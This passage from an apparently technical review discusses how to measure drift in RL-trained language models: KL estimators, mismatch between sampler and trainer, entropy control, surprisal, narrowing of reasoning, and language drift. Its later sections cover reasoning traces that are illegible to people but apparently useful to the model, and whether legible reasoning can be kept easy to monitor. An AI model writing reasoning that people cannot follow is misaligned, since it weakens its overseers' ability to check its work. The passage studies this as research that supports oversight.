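The true KL is 0.203, so k₂ is about 15% too low, though it is more accurate when the models are closer. When Schulman tested the estimators on two bell curves with a true KL of 0.005, k₂ was off by 0.2%. The standard deviation of k₁ was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k₂ and k₃. For a standard error of 10% of the true value, k₁ would need about 40,000 independent samples and k₃ about 200. A KL curve based on k₁ can therefore jump around, or drop below zero, even when the policy has not changed.

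But k₃ isn't always the better choice. Amini and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 that writes film reviews, trained it with DPO to write positive ones, and estimated the KL between the two models over whole texts. The simple estimator, k₁, gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k₃ gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the error in k₃'s average to numerical instability. The formula also suggests why k₃ can come out too low. When KL is this large, r is close to zero for most samples, so k₃ is about 1 nat below k₁. Rare samples with very large values of r have to make up the difference, and a batch may not contain any.

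Amini and colleagues' own method, the Rao–Blackwellised estimator, is named after a standard technique for reducing variance. It uses the chain rule for KL, adding up the exact next-token KL at every position of a sampled text. They prove that the estimator is correct on average, that its variance is never higher than the simple estimator's, and that it can't be negative. In the film-review test it lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples. It needs little extra computation because the models have already calculated the next-token distributions, but the program has to keep them in memory until it has computed the KL.

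All of these methods require text sampled from the policy at the settings used for scoring. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function that computes k₃, warns that on tokens from any other source the result estimates neither direction of KL. For example, if the sharpened policy samples at temperature 0.5 and the program scores the tokens at temperature 1, k₁ averages 0.424, about twice the true value, and k₃ averages 0.108, about half of it.

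### Disagreement between the sampler and the trainer

Reinforcement learning systems usually run the same weights in two programs: an inference engine that generates responses quickly and a trainer that computes the updates. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) explains why the two give different probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total, and the two programs add them in different orders.

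Li and colleagues measured the disagreement on two small Qwen3 models. It was below 0.001 nats per token when the inference engine used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and about 0.02 throughout training when the engine used 8-bit numbers, which make sampling faster. If a researcher took the policy's probabilities from the 8-bit engine and the reference model's from the trainer, the KL estimate would include this error. By comparison, KL was only about 0.01 nats per token in the earlier example of a policy that dropped nine of its ten story themes.

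The size of the problem also depends on the type of model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found only tiny differences in an ordinary model, but occasional very large ones in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A small rounding error can change which sub-networks the model uses.

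The average difference between the log-probabilities computed by the training and inference programs can be small even when some tokens differ substantially. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a Qwen3-1.7B run like this, in which some tokens differed by almost 1 nat. In one version of the run, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps. Estimates of the KL between the policy before and after each update stayed nearly flat, partly because positive and negative values of k₁ cancelled out. Reward stayed at around 0.93 in a run where the training and inference programs produced identical probabilities.

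Jiang also removed almost all of the mismatch in a larger model and saw no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps. That test may have been too short, because in one of the zero-mismatch comparisons the ordinary run began to deteriorate only after step 280.

Rounding can even change the policy's real entropy. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that many training programs round log-probabilities to BF16 before computing the ratio used for clipping. For a token with a surprisal between 4 and 8 nats, adjacent BF16 values are 0.03 apart. They prove that this rounding makes the ratio too high on average, so updates reach the upper clipping bound too early and the lower one too late. As with a tighter upper bound, entropy then tends to fall. When they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose in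 a *DAPO* run on Qwen3-8B where it had previously collapsed. The policy changed in both runs, but a researcher who saw only the original would have attributed the loss of entropy to the algorithm rather than the number format. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that this explains some published cases of entropy collapse.

### When training controls the entropy

Once a training program holds entropy at a target, the entropy curve mostly shows that target and is no longer independent evidence about drift.

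Several methods now control entropy during training. Petrenko and colleagues record the policy's entropy in the first iteration, then double the strength of an entropy-raising term whenever entropy is below that level and halve it whenever entropy is above. *EntroPIC* (2025) bases its correction on both the current distance from a target and the distance accumulated over earlier steps. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) keeps entropy between a lower and an upper bound. Chen and colleagues adjust the clipping bounds to follow a schedule, so developers can choose to make entropy rise and then fall, or oscillate as it declines.

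A controller can also meet its target while the policy loses variety. In the earlier example, where an answer's ten decision points narrowed, suppose entropy at the other 990 positions had risen from 0.1 to 0.114 nats. The mean would have stayed at 0.114, so the controller would have made no correction, even though almost all the paths through the decision points had disappeared.

The same reasoning applies to KL if a program adjusts the penalty coefficient β to keep KL at a target. With a fixed β, KL is still partly informative because it depends on the reward, but its level can't be compared between runs that use different values of β.

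In a controlled run, the strength of the correction is more informative than the entropy. If the controller has to keep increasing its coefficient to hold the same entropy, the rest of the training objective is probably pushing entropy down harder. Measurements that the controller doesn't act on also remain useful, such as entropy at chosen positions or the variety of finished answers. Researchers can compare runs with different targets to learn what entropy does. Petrenko and colleagues found that their controlled runs scored higher than the matching uncontrolled runs. This is evidence about the effect of the control method, which changes more than the average entropy.

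### What to report

Khoriaty and colleagues give a good example of stated sampling settings. They drew ten responses per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 1, with at most 100 new tokens, and ran the base model on raw prompts. For surprisal, entropy or KL figures to be comparable across papers, a report needs to state the following:

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Models | Which checkpoint wrote the text and which one scored it |
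| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and any other filter, and whether scoring used the same settings |
| Prompts | The prompt set and mix of tasks, the template given to each model, and any filtering of responses |
| Tokens counted | Whether the average includes copied text, template markers and stop tokens |
| Length | The limit on new tokens, and the average length at each checkpoint |
| Averaging | Per token, per response or total |
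| Units | Nats or bits, and the tokeniser; per-byte values if tokenisers differ |
| Probabilities | Full distributions or only the most likely tokens |
| KL | Direction, estimator, and number of samples |
| Software | The programs and number formats used for sampling and scoring |
| Control | Any entropy bonus, KL penalty or target, with its coefficient over time |

Researchers can also measure the error from their software directly. Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so their true KL is zero. If researchers run the full measurement then, with the same sampling and scoring programs they will use later, any apparent drift comes from the method.

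## Does low surprisal under the base model show that outputs have narrowed?

If a trained model's answers have low surprisal under the base model, the trained model is probably writing the kind of text that the base model was already likely to produce. Yue and colleagues used this reasoning to argue that RLVR makes a model more reliable without giving it new ways to reason. Low surprisal under the base model supports sharpening, but it can't show how many different solutions remain or whether the model has learned any new ones.

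### The perplexity test

In the test described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexities for answers from its SimpleRL-trained version fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers. The test used two problems chosen at random from AIME 2024, with 16 answers to each. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model's distribution. On the paper's project page, they extend this to all correct solutions from RL-trained models, but add that they don't claim RL could never take a model beyond its base.

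Thirty-two answers to two problems, all from one trained model, are far too few to support a conclusion about all reasoning paths. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) provides broader support by scoring answers to the 500 MATH500 problems with the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO-trained model's answers clustered heavily where the base model's likelihood was highest.

The claim that a solution "exists" in a distribution also needs a threshold, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. Yue and colleagues suggest that training could find a correct answer whose probability is one in 10,000 or 100,000, but almost certainly not one in ten billion. Perplexity can't show whether a problem meets such a threshold, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable, even if the base model often solves the problem by writing other correct texts.

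Later papers have adapted the test, sometimes changing which model scores the answers. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) cites Yue and colleagues' result but scores each answer with the model that wrote it. Low perplexity then means that the policy assigns high probability to its own answers, which can happen even if the base model assigns them very low probability.

### What low reference surprisal proves

Because KL is never negative, a policy's entropy can't exceed its reference surprisal. In the sharpening example, a reference surprisal of 0.816 would prove that entropy had fallen from its original 1.030, even without measuring the new entropy.

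The proof requires the total surprisal of whole answers sampled at temperature 1. Yue and colleagues measured per-token perplexity and used a temperature of 0.6 in their main experiments, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to their result. The proof also limits only the variety of texts, and that limit is loose, since a total surprisal of 200 nats would still allow about 10⁸⁷ equally likely answers.

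The number of different solutions is a separate matter. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of two correct solutions, A and B, and divides almost all the rest evenly among 40 wrong answers. It produces a third correct solution, C, about once in 20,000 attempts. The table compares the base model with three policies that never give a wrong answer.

| Model | A | B | C | Entropy | Reference surprisal |
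|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00005 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Keeps A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Keeps only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Keeps A and B, adopts C | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.64 |

Reference surprisal is far below the base model's level for all three policies. The policy that kept both common solutions and the one that lost B have the same reference surprisal. The third policy uses C a thousand times as often as the base model did, which most people would call learning, but its average surprisal is still low because 95% of its answers are common under the base model.

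### A few surprising steps in a predictable text

In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that a trained model might use more words for the same reasoning. If it restates parts of the question, the copied tokens have almost no surprisal and lower the average, as in the earlier example of an instruction to repeat the question. The steps that solve the problem could still have high surprisal under the base model.

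Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, provide evidence that makes this objection plausible. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced the base model's choice at only about 4% of positions, but accuracy reached 18.4%.

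Suppose 4% of the tokens in the trained model's answer are substitutions, and the base model gives each one a probability of 5%, which is a surprisal of about 3 nats. If the other 96% average 0.1 nats, the whole answer averages 0.216 nats per token. If the base model's own answers average 0.3 nats, the trained model's answer has lower average surprisal than they do, even though a 1,000-token answer would contain 40 tokens that the base model would rarely choose.

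An answer's total surprisal also depends on its length. The trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248. If average surprisal fell from 0.3 to 0.2 nats per token, the total would still rise from about 970 to 1,300 nats.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sharpening alone could reproduce the gain. They used power sampling, which needs no training and favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. On MATH-500, it improved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points across three base models, but RL scored 8 to 12 points higher still. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. The AIME test may underestimate what sharpening can do, because the sampler worked poorly on long answers. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

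### Tracking surprisal through training

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) repeated the perplexity measurement throughout training and also measured the perplexity of the base model's answers under the policy, using 16 answers per problem from four mathematics benchmarks. As training continued, the policy's answers became more likely under the base model, while the base model's answers became less likely under the policy.

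Almost any change to the policy would produce the second trend, at least for answers sampled at temperature 1, so the trend doesn't by itself show that the policy is abandoning its old solutions. The average surprisal of these answers rises and falls with forward KL, which starts at zero and can't be negative.

The correct old answers provide better evidence. With a right-or-wrong reward, the best policy keeps correct answers in their original proportions to one another, and Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that it never makes any of them less likely. Nguyen and colleagues found that the correct old answers became less likely, and that their perplexity was even higher than that of the old answers as a whole, so training had evidently done more than move probability from wrong answers to right ones.

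If the base model's answers become less likely under the trained policy, that doesn't prove that the policy lost a method. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model consistently opened its answers with "Alright", while the base model's openings varied. A change like this in the opening makes every old answer less likely, even if the mathematics that follows is unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the loss to interference between problems. Because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, an update that helps with one can lower the probability of correct solutions to another. They compared pairs of checkpoints from the same training run and found that pass@128 fell most where correct solutions had lost the most probability. This correlation suggests that surprisal on known correct solutions could serve as a warning sign, but pass@128 and the probability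 of correct solutions both decline as training goes on, which could explain much of the correlation.

The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing Python code and others in ordinary language. During training, the policy moved almost entirely to ordinary language, although the base model had been more accurate with code on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Classifying the answers revealed this narrowing, and perplexity could not have shown it.

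### Does lower entropy explain the loss of coverage?

Coverage here means pass@k for a large k. Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models score higher than their base models when k is small, but the base models overtake them as k grows. For Qwen2.5-32B on Minerva, the base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

Longer training widened the gap in one experiment. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

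| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the SimpleRL model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved those 19 plus four more.

Entropy usually falls in such runs, so the trained model may lose coverage simply because it samples too narrowly. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, another competition, this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower average entropy accounts for only part of the lost coverage.

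This control is more informative than the perplexity test because it changes entropy directly and then measures coverage. However, it matches only average entropy. A higher temperature adds most of its entropy at positions where the policy still spreads probability over several tokens, and it barely raises the probability of options that training has nearly eliminated.

For example, suppose a problem has two possible approaches and only the rarer one works. The base model gives it a probability of 10%, and training cuts this to 0.1%. At temperature 0.6, the base model would use it in about 2.5% of attempts, and almost certainly at least once in 128. The trained model would use it once in 100,000 attempts at temperature 0.6 and once in 2,150 at 0.9. Even at 0.9, it would have only a 6% chance of using the approach at least once in 128 attempts. Its average entropy could still match the base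 model's if its wording varied more.

The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that entropy fell at a few decisive positions, like the opening choices in the Countdown experiments. A weak KL penalty didn't preserve coverage either. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar to that of ordinary GRPO, but pass@128 was much lower.

### Scoring solutions written by other models

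Wu and colleagues measured coverage question by question, mainly for ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had undergone unusually long RLVR training. ProRL and the model it started from each had 8,192 attempts per question on mathematics problems and 2,048 on most other tasks. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,400 and neither solved 805. ProRL solved 36 questions that the starting model did not, and failed to solve 163 that the starting model did.

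Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that succeeds once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192. But if the two models were equally capable, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. In total, losses also outnumbered gains for every other model Wu and colleagues examined, though sometimes only narrowly. One 14-billion-parameter model had 23 losses and 8 gains.

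They then measured the surprisal, under ProRL and its starting model, of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Because other models wrote the solutions, this is held-out surprisal, whereas Yue and colleagues measured reference surprisal. The table converts some of the perplexities into an approximate change in surprisal.

| Solved by | Benchmark | Solutions written by | Perplexity before RL | Perplexity after RL | Change, nats per token |
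|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model only | AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.24 | 1.39 | +0.11 |
| Starting model only | AIME 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| ProRL only | Olympiad | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 1.28 | −0.10 |
| ProRL only | Olympiad | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.65 | 1.38 | −0.18 |
| Neither | AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.82 | 2.20 | +0.19 |
| Neither | AIME 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.76 | 14.91 | +0.53 |

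After ProRL training, outside solutions became less likely under the model on questions it had stopped solving and more likely on questions it had started solving. This held for both sources of these solutions and for every benchmark on which Wu and colleagues reported the comparison. Because every checkpoint scores the same text, this comparison links surprisal to the problems a model can solve more directly than the perplexity of the model's own answers does.

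But surprisal also rose on questions that neither model solved, so a rise alone doesn't identify a lost question. The fall on newly solved questions is more distinctive but rests on very few cases. Wu and colleagues count only three on the Olympiad benchmark for their main ProRL model. They also don't report perplexities for questions that both models solved, where a rise would mean that ProRL had moved away from these writing styles without losing the ability to answer.

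### Counting solutions and finding new ones

Researchers have to identify a policy's strategies to find out whether it uses fewer of them. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B-Base with a version trained on mathematics. Each model answered each of 240 questions from six benchmarks 16 times, and a language model described the strategy in each answer so that answers with the same strategy could be grouped. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. It fell on all six benchmarks, with the largest falls on programming.

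In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. These strategies weren't necessarily new, since one that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of sets of 16 answers. Still, although the trained model had narrowed on average, it often used some strategies that were rare or absent in the base model.

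RL doesn't always lead to low surprisal under the base model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and another with a new objective. The model trained with the new objective produced 15 correct answers to three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor the GRPO model had solved. All 15 had high perplexity under both of those models. Choosing problems that the base model failed makes high perplexity more likely, but these answers show that training can reward text far from what the base model would normally write. Such answers could easily go unnoticed in an average over all 30 problems.

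*SAGE* (2026) treats high perplexity under the base model as a sign of rarer reasoning. In samples of 64 answers per model to two AIME geometry problems, its training methods produced more high-perplexity answers than standard GRPO. But a familiar method explained in unusual words can also have high perplexity, so this measure has the same weakness as using low surprisal to show that outputs have narrowed.

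Sharpening can even increase coverage. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to once in 100. The probability of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 2.5% to 92%, even if the policy learns no new solution. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Cheng and colleagues saw pass@1 rise from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found a smaller gain when they followed OLMo-2-1B through RLVR on school-level word problems. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%.

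The training that comes before RL may affect whether outputs narrow. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started from intermediate checkpoints of a model's pretraining. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL raised pass@1 but did little for pass@k at larger k, and sometimes lowered it. When RL started directly from the same checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. The paper's hypothesis is that supervised fine-tuning had already shown the model correct solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refined them.

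## Does high surprisal under the base model show a loss of fluency?

High surprisal under the base model means the base model would rarely write the text. This is true of broken English, but also of a Chinese sentence in an English answer, an ordinary word used consistently with a private meaning, and a correct solution that the base model seldom finds. Low surprisal doesn't prove fluency either, because a phrase repeated a hundred times is easy to predict.

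### Translation models that drifted away from English

In an early and clear case of language drift, the text became both broken and surprising. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, set up a game between two translation models. The first translated a French image caption into English, and the second translated that English message into German. The second model learned from correct German captions. The first received a reward equal to the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German caption. The reward did not require the message to remain English.

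The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation. The last two rows show results with further rewards added to the original one.

| Reward for the first model | English messages | German translations |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the game) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translation only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Plus likelihood under a language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
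| Plus match with the image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the translation reward alone, the German improved while the English deteriorated. One message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. One model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that called for "child", although no training data connected the two words. The surprisal of the English messages under a separate language model, trained on Wikipedia articles, rose quickly.

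The next step was to reward messages for being likely under a language model, which directly penalises surprisal. This repaired much of the English, but the first model now overused common tokens, including quotation marks, which are frequent in language-modelling datasets and rare in captions. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, its message left out the colour and ended with stray quotation marks.

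A reward for matching the image brought the messages closer to the human translations, but messages produced without that reward had slightly lower surprisal. Choosing the version with lower surprisal would therefore have selected the one that preserved less of the meaning.

Lee and colleagues also counted the different tokens in the messages. The model trained only on the translation reward used 3,197 across the test captions, up from 2,867 before the game, but each message became more repetitive, with an average of 9.2 different tokens, down from 12.0. With the language-model reward, the total across the captions fell to 2,438.

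### Why repeated text has low surprisal

Language models learn from documents in which a phrase that has just appeared, such as a name, a refrain or the start of each item in a list, is likely to appear again. After a phrase has occurred several times in a row, the context is strong evidence that it will occur once more. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) describes the resulting loop, in which each repetition makes the next one more probable, so a program that always looks for the most probable text can get stuck.

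Suppose a model is given a ten-token nonsense phrase over and over, and the phrase's average surprisal is 4 nats per token the first time, 1.5 the second, 0.3 the third and 0.02 after that. The average over 20 repetitions is 0.31 nats per token, and over 100 it is 0.08. If ordinary prose averages 2.5 nats per token under the same model, the text with 100 repetitions has about one thirtieth of the average surprisal of ordinary prose.

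The repetitive messages in the translation game had high surprisal, probably because they were short and their other words were out of order. Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French caption because the first model otherwise tended to keep sending the same token. Without that limit, the messages might have been even worse but had much lower average surprisal.

Researchers should therefore treat unusually low surprisal as a warning too, and count repeated phrases directly. Comparing the surprisal of the policy's text with the range for human texts of the same kind would catch values that are unusually high or low.

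### Four causes of high surprisal

A rise in reference surprisal has at least four possible causes. The policy may be writing broken sentences. It may have switched to another language or register, such as legal prose. It may be using words in a private but consistent way, as with "punk". Or it may be writing correct content to which the base model assigns low probability, like the 15 correct competition answers that had high perplexity under Qwen3-4B-Base.

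An average can't separate most of these. The table uses invented figures for a 500-token answer in which ordinary tokens average 0.4 nats.

| Cause | Surprising tokens | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.40 |
| Broken grammar | 150 tokens at 5 nats | 1.78 |
| Another language | 4 switches at 9 nats each | 0.47 |
| Private usage | One word used 20 times, at 10 nats and then 2 nats | 0.48 |
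| Unexpected correct content | 5 decisive tokens at 8 nats each | 0.48 |

Grammar that breaks down throughout an answer clearly raises its average surprisal, but the other three causes produce nearly the same average as each other, all close to normal. A threshold of 1 nat would miss these three causes, and a threshold of 0.45 nats would flag a correct new solution as often as a private vocabulary.

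Surprisal at each position gives more information than an average over the answer. If the model switches into Chinese, surprisal should peak at the first Chinese token and then return to normal, because the base model can also predict Chinese. A private word should become less surprising as the answer goes on, because its earlier uses are in the context. Unexpected content and private usage may both produce a few high peaks in otherwise predictable text, so someone has to tell them apart by reading the text, checking the answer or testing whether another reader can follow it.

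### Is switching languages a fault?

Language mixing became well known through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Sullivan and Koller, its developers reported that its output was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers tested a reward for keeping to one language, using a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning. With it, consistency was stable, and performance was about the same on mathematics and slightly worse on programming.

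That slight loss suggests the mixing may have been useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this more directly by comparing ordinary output with output restricted to a single language. On MATH500, answers were more accurate when the model could mix English and Chinese, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper identifies RLVR as the training stage that triggers the mixing.

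However, language mixing doesn't always help. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing persisted in DeepSeek-R1 despite the consistency reward. When the questions were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, forcing the model to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved its performance. Whether a switch helps therefore depends on the languages involved, and a peak in surprisal would look the same either way.

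Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether language mixing counts as language drift, because bilingual people also switch languages in ordinary conversation. Mixing makes the reasoning hard to follow for a user who can't read Chinese, even if the text in each language is fluent.

### Illegible reasoning

Some reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its final answer) are stranger than a mixture of two languages. Sullivan and Koller quote part of a trace from OpenAI's GPT-5, found during an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The excerpt includes the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by an ordinary remark about the final steps of some code.

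A model may be using high-surprisal text even when it looks like gibberish to people. Sullivan and Koller report a finding by Jose (2025) that several advanced reasoning models write illegible passages within otherwise valid traces, and that removing those passages considerably reduces performance. They conclude that the text is legible to the model, although it is meaningless to people.

Removing an illegible passage could also hurt performance because it gives the model less text to process before it answers, or because it leaves the model with a context unlike anything it would have written. A better test would replace the passage with other text of the same length. If performance still fell, the original words probably carried information.

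Sullivan and Koller ran a related test on their own small models. They replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from a different question, then measured how likely the model was to give its original answer. The probability fell in every case, by 0.34 to 0.46 on average for the RLVR-trained Gemma models and by 0.84 to 0.92 for the Qwen models. This shows that the models used the content of the reasoning, not only its length. But the substituted reasoning also contained the wrong numbers, which could have made a wrong answer more likely.

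Legibility is also difficult to judge. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies define it inconsistently, and that a trace can read smoothly while leaving out steps that only a strong model could fill in. *CLORE* (2026) asks three commercial language models what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, and averages their estimates. Its instructions put corrupted text and garbled mixtures of languages in the same category as digressions, so a fluent digression would count as illegible even though its surprisal could be ordinary.

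### Forward KL counts narrowing as language drift

The forward-KL definition that Sullivan and Koller use for language drift can give a worse score to fluent text than to nonsense.

Suppose human writers phrase an answer in two equally common ways and write a certain gibberish string once in a billion answers. One policy uses the first phrasing 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Another uses each phrasing 25% of the time and writes the gibberish the other 50%.

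| Policy | Forward KL from human writing | Surprisal of its text under the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One phrasing almost always | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Gibberish half the time | 0.69 | 10.71 |

By their definition, the fluent policy has drifted more than twice as far as the one that writes gibberish. Surprisal under the human distribution has faults, but we can use it to tell which policy writes gibberish.

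The proof that RLVR permits unlimited drift has the same weakness. It constructs a policy that almost always writes the reasoning humans would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Moving towards this policy never lowers the expected reward, while forward KL grows without limit. But the proof would also work with a policy that almost always wrote one clear textbook explanation.

Drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit because the example answers are a fixed target, and the theorem assumes that the policy's average surprisal on them never rises during training. The policy therefore stays within some fixed distance of the examples, which are a fixed distance from human writing. That limit could be very large, and Sullivan and Koller point out that a supervised run may drift further than an RLVR run.

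Greater accuracy alone can raise forward KL and so count as "language drift", which matters for the theorem that capping drift also limits reward. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise give one common wrong answer. A policy that keeps their reasoning exactly as it is but answers correctly 99% of the time has a forward KL of 0.14 nats. At 99.9999% accuracy, forward KL rises to 1.06 nats.

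Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come from the answers alone but argue that it should still count. On a question that people usually get wrong, human-like reasoning would normally lead to a wrong answer, so if a policy wrote the same reasoning and then answered correctly, the words must have changed meaning. This argument is reasonable for policies that keep the faulty reasoning. But a policy could also learn to write the correct reasoning that people produce only occasionally, which a reader could easily follow.

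They also say that the theorem doesn't establish how steeply drift must rise with reward. For a given improvement, a developer might have to accept a lot of strange language or almost none. They conclude that people can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks, but the theorem alone doesn't support this, because its measure of drift isn't a measure of readability.

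### Could other models follow the reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller avoid this problem by testing whether other models can follow a trace. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, using either RLVR or supervised fine-tuning. Five random seeds for each combination gave 30 runs. They cut every reasoning trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of its length, and asked three small instruction-tuned models to guess the policy's final answer. These models didn't see the question, and a guess counted if it matched the policy's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

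The last two columns show the difference in legibility between the RLVR and supervised traces, measured as the area between their curves. A negative number means readers guessed less well from the RLVR traces. The final column compares checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after supervised training | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
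| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

RLVR made the reasoning harder to follow in two of the three models. Sullivan and Koller attribute the exception to how much each model could already do. Before training, Qwen's combined accuracy, which counts correct first and last answers, was about 61%, but it often carried on and invented another question. RLVR could therefore raise its reward mainly by teaching it to stop. Llama and Gemma had combined accuracies of only 8% and 3%, so they had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that language drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour, and not when sharpening its existing behaviour is enough.

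With only three models and one dataset, we can't rule out that other differences between the model families explain the result. The experiment also didn't measure surprisal, so we don't know whether the less legible traces were less likely under the base models. We could test the hypothesis by measuring surprisal for each token. If it holds, much of any rise in reference surprisal should come from the stop token for Qwen, but should be spread through the reasoning for Llama and Gemma.

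The published examples suggest that some drift wouldn't raise surprisal much. One question asks for the price of grooming a dog after a 30% discount from $100. The RLVR-trained Llama model writes that "the cost of the dog is $100", then correctly concludes that the grooming costs $70. The quoted sentence gives the price of the grooming as the price of the dog, but it is grammatical and all its words are common. Another trace contains the calculation "2 - 25 = 23", in which the 2 and the 25 are in the wrong order.

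The legibility score may also penalise text that is easy to understand but long-winded. Several of the RLVR traces restate the question at length before doing any arithmetic. A reader who sees only the first half of such a trace may not reach the decisive calculation, whereas the first half of a concise trace often includes it. The supervised models learned from human-written solutions, which tend to be shorter in the published examples.

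In a second test, models trained in the same way but with different random seeds read one another's traces. RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models understood each other less well than the supervised ones did (−0.17 and −0.09), while RLVR-trained Qwen models understood each other better (+0.56). Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. Another explanation is that less accurate models are worse readers, since in each family the method that produced the more accurate models also produced the better readers. But the differences kept the same signs when accuracy was similar (−0.15 for Llama, −0.14 for Gemma and +0.39 for Qwen), which makes that explanation less likely.

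### Can the policy still predict human writing?

Researchers commonly check a model for damage by measuring held-out surprisal, the policy's surprisal on fixed human text. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025), for example, tracks perplexity on WikiText-103 and would treat a marked increase as a sign of damage to the model's general ability to generate language.

High surprisal under the base model is not reliable evidence of a loss of fluency. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with their RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, news and chat conversations. The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity, even on chat and instruction data, and the gap remained after both kinds of model were trained further on each collection. Yet people preferred talking to the RLHF models, which also had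 lower perplexity on their own text than the base models had on theirs.

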